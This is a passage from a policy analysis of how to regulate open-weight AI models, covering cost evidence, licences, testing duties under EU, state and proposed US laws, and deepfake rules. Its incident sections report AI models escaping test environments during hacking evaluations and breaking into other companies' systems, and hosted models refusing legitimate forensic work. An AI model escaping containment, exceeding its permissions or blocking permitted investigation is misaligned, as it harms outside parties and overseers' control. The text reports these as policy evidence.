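About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The proposals for tiered access would leave most of these models open. The adoption figures are therefore good evidence of what users would lose under a general ban, but not of what they would lose if only the most capable models were restricted.

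In the best-known estimate of savings, the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue calculate that the best reallocation of work to open models would cut average spending by more than 70%, saving about $25 billion a year worldwide. MIT Sloan reports their finding that open models achieve about 90% of the performance of closed models at release and cost 87% less to run, yet process only 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

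Buyers have not made this saving, and to do so they would have to move most of their work from closed models to open ones. Suppose every closed model costs $100 for a given amount of work and every open one costs $13. If closed models do 80% of the work, the average price is $82.60. Cutting that average by 70% would require closed models' share of the work to fall to about 14%.

Buyers show little sign of switching to open models on a large scale for a lower price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. Customers used closed models for high-value work and open models for large volumes of cheaper work. Buyers may find it costly to switch, or they may be paying for reliability that benchmarks miss, in which case part of the estimated saving from switching is not real. Other buyers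 may respond even less to price, because *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, with large companies that negotiate contracts absent.

Cheap open models might still benefit people who never switch to them by holding down the prices of closed models, but none of these figures measures that effect.

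Other evidence is less direct or comes from interested parties. A Linux Foundation study, as summarised by the open-source AI software project PyTorch, found that about 63% of companies use open models. Meta commissioned the study, and both Meta and the Linux Foundation signed the July letter. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models specifically, so they had to reason from open-source software, which is projected in one study to contribute about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run.

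The supply of open models also depends on company strategy. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a developer, so developers that release open models must expect a longer-term advantage. If that expectation changes, they may stop releasing them even if no regulator requires it.

### Research and national self-reliance

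Some research is impossible without weights. A hosted model usually returns only its answers, while a researcher who has the weights can follow the calculations inside the model, alter them and see what changes. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its output, is done this way. One organisation told NTIA that researchers had used the weights of Mistral 7B to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. The researchers who used open models to get past closed models' safeguards also needed weights. Their work gave attackers a method, but it also revealed a weakness that the owners of closed models needed to know about.

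A restriction that gave researchers gated access would preserve some of this work, but they would need permission to study a model, possibly from a developer that would dislike the results. NTIA's commenters gave examples of useful research but did not estimate how much of it a narrow restriction would prevent.

Countries also want models that a foreign company or government cannot switch off. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, whose weights, training data and code are all public. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the first generation from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and later trained the larger model on about 2 trillion more. Training the larger model took about 7.1 × 10^24 operations in total,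 which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Apertus shows that a small, rich country can build its own model, although Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail other open-weight ones. A country without a supercomputer has to download a model, and the most popular ones are Chinese. It can keep running its copy whatever happens abroad, but it depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

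### Hugging Face's defence

The most concrete evidence that open weights help defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent entered through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. The agent then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

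Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models. The log contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Brookings, Claude Opus and Fable were among the models that refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems.

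OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment during an internal hacking evaluation. Keeping weights private had not prevented the attack, and the safeguards on other private models hindered the response.

This was a single incident, and the account comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models and which signed the July letter. The days saved are the difference between analysis with AI and the usual methods, not between open and closed models. A hosted model might have worked as well if its provider had vetted Hugging Face's security team beforehand. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

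### How rules on use reach an open model

A developer that publishes weights can still attach conditions through the licence, which gives legal permission to use and share the model. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost any use, while custom licences such as Llama's include an acceptable-use policy, a list of things users may not do. A model card describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what its limits are. The website that hosts the weights can add its own conditions.

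These tools are weak as developers now use them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026:

| Tool | Share of models with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 99.6% | Many warnings are vague, and only 75.2% of models had specific safety information |
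| Acceptable-use policy | 21.2% | Users may never see it or agree to it |
| Explicit licence | 85.0% | 61.4% of all the models had a permissive licence, which leaves little room for limits on use |

A typical model card might warn that the model can produce harmful content but not explain what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. Cards also seldom disclose whether the developer distilled the model from another one. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest.

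Acceptable-use policies have legal problems as well. US courts are generally sceptical of terms behind a link if the user had no clear notice of them. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring the user to accept anything, so a separate list of banned uses conflicts with the licence. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, combine permissive licences with a usage policy that their model cards do not mention. It is also uncertain whether the licences themselves are enforceable, because they rely on copyright, which may not protect weights that no human wrote.

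Developers cannot monitor private copies, so rules on use mainly bind people who were already willing to follow them. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card, standard use policies and a revised Apache licence that includes those policies. They also want hosts to take reports of misuse, remove models repeatedly linked to it, and make users acknowledge the rules before downloading.

The Apertus team already requires users to agree to its policy before they download the weights, and it can send them updates. This ensures that those users are notified of the policy. But the team also publishes the models under Apache 2.0, so those users can pass copies to people who never agreed to it.

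A law could make the duties of hosts compulsory. NTIA observed that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so takedown requests are more likely to work against them than against small models. Developers can also avoid hosts altogether. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult and leave future research to measure whether better cards, policies and licences would reduce misuse.

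### A safe harbour for open releases

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer want to encourage open releases and test them first. They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release open weights too irregularly to plan around. The leading American companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models.

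In exchange for this protection, or "safe harbour", a company would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passes an independent risk evaluation. Any firm with servers could then offer the models, and competition among hosts would push prices towards the cost of computing.

Like a release licence, this would require testing before publication, but publication would be the normal outcome. It would bind only the companies that accept the trade. Jamison and Yu's estimate suggests that openness is expensive for developers, so the legal protection would have to be valuable. The protection would also have to be narrow, since companies that meet to discuss security could also discuss prices. Hedlin instead proposes that the US government promise developers tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that meet set standards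 of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery.

### Acting before the harm

One objection is that rules on use come too late. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. By then people would have copies, and a penalty for misuse would not deter an attacker who expected to escape or die.

Supporters reply that controls further down the chain can still be in place before an attack. A supplier can refuse to sell dangerous materials, and a software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Stout argues that open models help because a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas a local model could check emails and review logs cheaply. DARPA, the US military's research agency, released the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source.

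NTIA's answer was the policymaking runway, since closed models can give warning of what open models will soon do. If officials need E months to evaluate a new capability and A months to act, a restriction arrives in time only if:

E + A < L

Here L is the lag between closed and open models. The AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking. NTIA's study took nine months from the executive order to the report. A government that began its inquiry when the warning came would probably be too late, so governments would need to settle their tests, thresholds and legal powers beforehand. If a capability appears first in an open model, there is no lead time.

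The reply is most convincing where an offender needs something that others control, such as a regulated material. It is weaker for hacking, where an attacker may need only a computer and a target with unpatched software. For biological weapons, controls on materials can work before an attack, but one supplier's failure to check could be enough to defeat them, and the damage could be enormous. NTIA kept restrictions in reserve for dangers like these. Its position is therefore closer to the case for release licences than the public dispute suggests, since both would restrict a model that proved dangerous enough. A licence requires the developer to provide evidence of safety before publishing, whereas NTIA's plan relies on the government finding evidence of danger in time to act.

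## The case for testing every capable model, open or closed

Another group wants a developer's duties to depend on what its model can do, rather than on whether it sells access or gives the weights away. If a model could help someone spread a virus or break into a power company, the developer would have to test it and reduce the risk. The developer of a less capable model would have few duties, even if it released the weights.

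### Anthropic's three requests

Dario Amodei took this position in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, while US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. He named two dangers and argued that the ban would address neither. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so whether Chinese companies publish other models hardly matters. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in dangerous ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to this risk, but the attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses.

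He asked for three other measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he believes can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

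Amodei argued that lawmakers should not decide in advance whether open weights are more dangerous, because tests can settle the question. This is only partly right, because tests can measure how much a model helps someone make a virus but not how long a health service would take to produce a vaccine. Amodei's own argument that biology favours attackers depends on both. He also accepted that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

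In June, Amodei called for mandatory tests covering weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He did not say in July what should happen to a model that fails. If the government can block such a model, the proposal works much like a release licence for open-weight models, except that hosted models need to pass too.

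Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no open-weight ones. Its testing proposal would apply to its own Claude models, which makes it less self-serving than a ban on open weights would be. The crackdown on distillation would protect its business more directly.

In August, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion about testing. He considers publishing weights a business decision that should not exempt a company from safety duties. During a hacking test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's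 systems.

Developers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The duty to test is then the same for open and closed models, but the test is harder for the open one. This answers the common complaint that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out their safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, though a provider can at least cut off a customer who does.

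### The European rules

The EU's AI Act already works largely this way. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

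Many open-weight models do not meet these conditions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider loses the exemption if it charges for the model, limits it to research, or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama models appear not to qualify for the exemption.

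The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it has published the weights.

People who modify a model usually have far fewer duties than the original developer. Under the guidelines, they count as providers only if they use more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so whoever does it will probably have no duties under these rules. The original developer therefore has to consider such changes before release.

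A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Under the Code, a signatory must protect a model's weights only until it publishes or deletes them, and is exempt for any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

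Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers.

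SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but its security requirement applies only to unreleased weights. Developers choose their own risk thresholds instead of having to pass a test set by the law, and the state can penalise them for breaking their published commitments.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that dropped this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

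Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Anthropic was the first major AI company to endorse the bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They contrast Anthropic's support for successively stronger state laws with OpenAI's strategy of getting states to adopt a common baseline.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed national duties that would go further than the voluntary reviews in the June executive order:

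| Measure | Threshold | Main duty | Penalty | Status | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Enforceable since August 2026 | No exemption |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force | No exemption |
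| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Effective January 2027 | No exemption |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations; more duties for big spenders | Reports, audits, outside assessment | Up to $1 million per violation per day | House committee | Publishing weights can require a new report |
| Secure AI Development Act | "Frontier" models | Give the NSA access 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | Senate committee | Access comes before the weights are public |
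| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Take part in Energy Department testing | At least $1 million a day | Senate committee | Open-source release counts as deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue | Be able to throttle or shut down the model | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order | House committee | Developers cannot shut down private copies |

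The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the bills. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. It grew out of their June draft of a broader Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it remained in September.

The bill has three levels of requirements. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department and pay for an annual independent audit. A developer with $5 billion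 in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside organisation to report at least every six months on whether its precautions were adequate.

In the bill, "adequate" means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Information does not count towards this risk if people can already get it from somewhere other than a foundation model. An open-weight developer could therefore argue that the information is already in a textbook, but not that a rival's open model already provides it. This rule is stricter than the marginal-risk test, which also takes existing models into account.

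Publishing weights counts as deployment. If a developer offers a model as a service and later publishes its weights, the publication can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report. The security duty, like California's, covers only weights that are not public.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict it. The first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

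The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. There is also doubt about who would handle the rules, licences and incident reports. They would all go through a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in one line of its definitions.

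Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act is more limited. It would make developers register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and technical details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the government could not refuse approval or require the developer to reduce a risk. Sharing weights early matters little to a developer about to publish them, but a closed developer would be handing over its most valuable secret. If the NSA found a serious danger in an open model, it might have only three weeks to warn people before the weights were published, which could not be undone.

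Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Developers would have to take part in Energy Department tests and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not deploy a model without complying, and this ban explicitly covers open-source release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's testers would try to break the model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those they expect from attackers.

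Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down completely, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so in an emergency. It would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the systems concerned, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. A developer that gives away its model's weights may earn too little from the model to be covered.

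### What the duties have changed

SB 53's clearest effect is that a government can now enforce large developers' safety commitments. Several developers already had voluntary frameworks, but SB 53 made it unlawful for them to ignore the ones they had published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

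In Europe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The Code therefore began without several of the most important publishers of open weights, although the Act applies to them whether or not they sign.

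Companies have also disclosed serious incidents, but it is hard to credit the laws for this. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Meta reported the Muse Spark breach on 5 August, almost four weeks after it opened the model to the public. SB 53 probably did not require reports of these incidents, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition. California will not publish its first summary of the reports it receives until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet see how many there have been.

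Transparency in general has not improved. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-based academic project, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, though some of the drop came from changes to the criteria and the addition of new companies. IBM and Meta have both published open-weight models, but IBM scored 95 and Meta scored 31. Companies that publish weights can evidently meet disclosure duties, but they do not necessarily disclose much else. The index came out before SB 53 took effect and before the EU could impose fines, so it does not measure the effect of either.

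Frameworks, signatures and incident reports show whether companies follow procedures, but they do not measure whether the rules have prevented harm or led a developer to delay a dangerous release. The companies behind the July incidents had already published frameworks, so a framework alone does not prevent incidents, though the frameworks may have prevented worse ones. The number of fines is not yet a useful measure either, because the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

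### When an equal duty works as a ban

Critics object that a rule can apply the same terms to all models and still, in effect, prohibit open weights. If a law requires every developer to monitor users and be able to switch the model off, an open-weight developer can comply only by not publishing the weights.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A central complaint from open-source developers was that they could not do this to other people's copies, and legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned that people would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to switch off.

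Even after the amendment, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version someone else had made from it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Someone who spent more than $10 million on substantial fine-tuning would take over responsibility, but most fine-tuning costs far less, so an open-weight developer would have had to anticipate what strangers might do with the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

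So far, the duties in force do not amount to a ban on open weights. SB 53 omits the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. An open-weight developer can publish a framework, test its model and report the incidents it learns about. The EU's duties are more demanding because the provider must reduce the risks, but Mistral signed the Code and continued to publish weights.

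The AI Kill Switch Act could effectively ban the companies it covers from releasing open-weight models if it requires them to be able to shut down every copy, rather than only the copies they run. Limiting the duty to copies under the company's control, as California's legislators did, would remove the conflict with open release. It would also leave the government unable to shut down a dangerous open model through its developer.

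The FRONTIER Act does not require a shutdown capability, but its emergency orders have the same limit. An order would apply by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. If the model had open weights, the order could stop the developer from publishing them further, but an unconnected person who had already downloaded them and was running them independently would probably be free to continue.

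Its standard for adequate precautions could also favour hosted models. Suppose a model's expected benefit is B and its expected harm without monitoring is H. A hosted provider's monitoring prevents a share m of that harm. The model then meets the standard if:

- Hosted: B > (1 − m)H
- Open-weight: B > H

If a model's benefit (B) is 10, its harm (H) is 20 and monitoring prevents 80% of that harm, the hosted version passes because its remaining harm is only 4. The open version fails unless openness more than doubles the benefit. If monitoring prevents less than half of the harm, both versions fail. The standard therefore separates open from hosted models only when monitoring prevents enough harm to change the result.

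Supporters of equal duties can accept this result, since the open version is more dangerous in the example. But a law should then set the acceptable level of risk and let developers choose how to meet it. Amodei mentioned recent research on modular training that might make open-weight models safer. If a rule required account monitoring, such methods would not count towards compliance, even if they worked.

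The FRONTIER Act would not directly penalise a developer for failing its standard. The outside assessor would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to reply within 14 days. The assessor could not block the release, but would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. Commerce could later write rules on when corrections become compulsory. As introduced, the bill therefore falls far short of banning open weights, but it also would not guarantee that an unsafe model stayed private.

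### Who can afford the tests

In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick argued that Anthropic opposed a ban while asking for measures that would make good open models much harder to produce. He accepted that safety testing matters, but warned that legally required testing can become expensive box-checking that protects the largest companies from competition because only they can afford it.

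A threshold limits this problem. An Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $110 million, so the FRONTIER Act would not apply to a student or a small start-up. Developers at the lowest level would only have to submit reports, and audits would begin at $1 billion of spending.

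Above that level, the rules could still favour the biggest companies. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, then over three years it would take 1.5% of a $1 billion budget and 0.15% of a $10 billion one. Neither share seems likely to drive a company out of the market. Delay could matter more, especially for an open-weight developer that earns nothing from its model during testing and whose model will soon be out of date.

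Techdirt also attacked the request for a crackdown on distillation, arguing that testing would catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, so the crackdown would add nothing to safety and only hold back cheaper competitors. This is a good reply to Amodei's fear of misuse, but it does not answer his fear of an authoritarian government gaining the lead, because such a government could decline to submit its models. That concern would apply equally to closed Chinese models and has little to do with open weights.

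The FRONTIER Act may also have the EU's gap on distillation, since its definition of training compute does not mention the operations used to train a teacher model. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The developer of a dangerous distilled model could therefore have no duty to report under the bill, whether or not it published the weights.

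## The case for regulating synthetic media directly

A small image generator is enough to make a fake nude picture of a classmate, and neither a release licence nor a testing duty for the most capable models would affect such a generator. Supporters of a fourth position therefore want the law to target harmful images, audio and video, and the people who make and spread them, whichever model they used.

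One reason to regulate synthetic media directly is that it is already causing harm, whereas rules on catastrophic risk rest largely on forecasts. After xAI gave its chatbot Grok a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, users of the social network X created and shared large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls, as Seck and Maier (2026) report in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. The victims are also identifiable. A woman who finds a fake of herself can report it, ask a website to remove it and give evidence in court.

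Rules based on capability also miss most of the tools involved, because image generators need little compute. Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe found that the AI Act's safeguards against these images applied only to models with systemic risk. Even for those models, the Code of Practice let developers decide whether to include such images among the risks they assessed.

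The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, believed existing legislation was sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. She relied mainly on the Digital Services Act, which makes platforms remove illegal content once they know about it and makes the largest ones assess the risks of new features. But the act covers platforms and search engines, not a separate app that undresses people in photos, whose users can then send the images to each other privately. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the new ban, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived "lacuna in the law".

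### Crimes and civil claims

The most direct kind of rule punishes the person who publishes the image. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images that have been made or altered by technical means and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. This includes forgeries made with ordinary photo-editing software as well as those made with AI.

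If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting, and that what it depicts is not a matter of public concern. If it shows a minor, it is enough to prove that the publisher intended to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse anyone. Threatening to publish is a separate offence, which covers blackmailers who never post anything. Agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

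These crimes apply to users. A developer does not commit one merely by offering an image generator, nor does someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it private. Sexual images of children are different because older laws prohibit them. According to Masnick, police have arrested several people for making such images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them.

Civil claims let victims act without waiting for a prosecutor. California has allowed people to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves since 2020, and a 2025 amendment extended liability to companies that knowingly provide services to the sites that make these deepfakes. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes beyond sexual images by letting people sue over unauthorised imitations of their voice or likeness. A company can also be liable if its tool's main purpose is to make such imitations.

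The DEFIANCE Act, which would create a national right to sue over sexual deepfakes, has made less progress. It passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### Removal within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also required platforms to set up a removal process by 19 May 2026, because a conviction alone does not take a picture off the internet. The duty covers public websites and apps that mainly host user content, and those that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Email services, broadband providers and most sites that select their own content are exempt.

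The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request. The request must identify the image, explain why they believe in good faith that it is non-consensual, and give contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. If the platform does not, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains the procedure.

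Since the duty covers both real and forged images, the platform does not have to work out whether AI was involved. But it only has to search for identical copies. Anyone with an image generator can make a new variation in seconds, and the victim then has to find it and send another request.

### Labels and marks

Labelling rules are much broader than criminal offences and removal duties because they also cover harmless material. A faked speech by a president and a picture of a dragon may both need a mark. The rules aim to help people and software recognise synthetic media, so the argument about identifiable victims supports them less than it supports offences and removal duties.

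Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places labelling duties on providers and professional users of AI, but not on private users. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect, for example with a watermark or metadata. The marks must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the marking duty does not apply to standard editing aids or to tools that leave the user's material substantially unchanged. Professional users must visibly label deepfakes and text on matters of public interest, as SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

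Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Companies can also sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which sets out ways to comply.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on AI services, platforms and users. AI services must put visible labels on material that could confuse or mislead the public, and add hidden labels to the metadata of the files they produce. Platforms must check uploaded files for that metadata. They must label a post as AI-generated if they find the metadata, as possibly AI-generated if they find none but the user declares that AI made the material, and as suspected AI-generated if there is neither metadata nor a declaration but they detect signs of AI. Users must declare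 synthetic material when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask an AI service for a file without a visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden information in the output that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, offer users a visible label, and supply a free tool that checks whether their system made a file. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and camera makers from 2028.

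### Bans on tools

Lawmakers can also prohibit the tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act. The bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

A provider breaks the rules if it markets a system for either purpose. It also breaks them if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, "without requiring significant technical modification". Safeguards could include removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. A general-purpose image generator therefore remains legal if its provider has reasonable safeguards. An app intended to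 make intimate images of real people must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

The ban on use applies to deployers who set out to make the prohibited material. But the AI Act does not count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so criminal law has to deal with a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photo at home. An EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise producing such images and then making them accessible to the public. A fake image of an adult that its maker never shares can fall outside both laws.

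Fines under the new bans can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that the lower figure applies to small companies. A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €70,000, though regulators could also order it off the market.

The intimate-image ban covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The earlier drafts had the same limit, and Seck and Maier observed that those drafts would not necessarily cover many of the Grok images, which showed women in bikinis.

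Minnesota adopted a broader ban in 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users add realistic intimate body parts to a photo of an identifiable person. The law took effect on 1 August, but an appeals court put it on hold on 2 October while xAI challenges it.

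### Election rules

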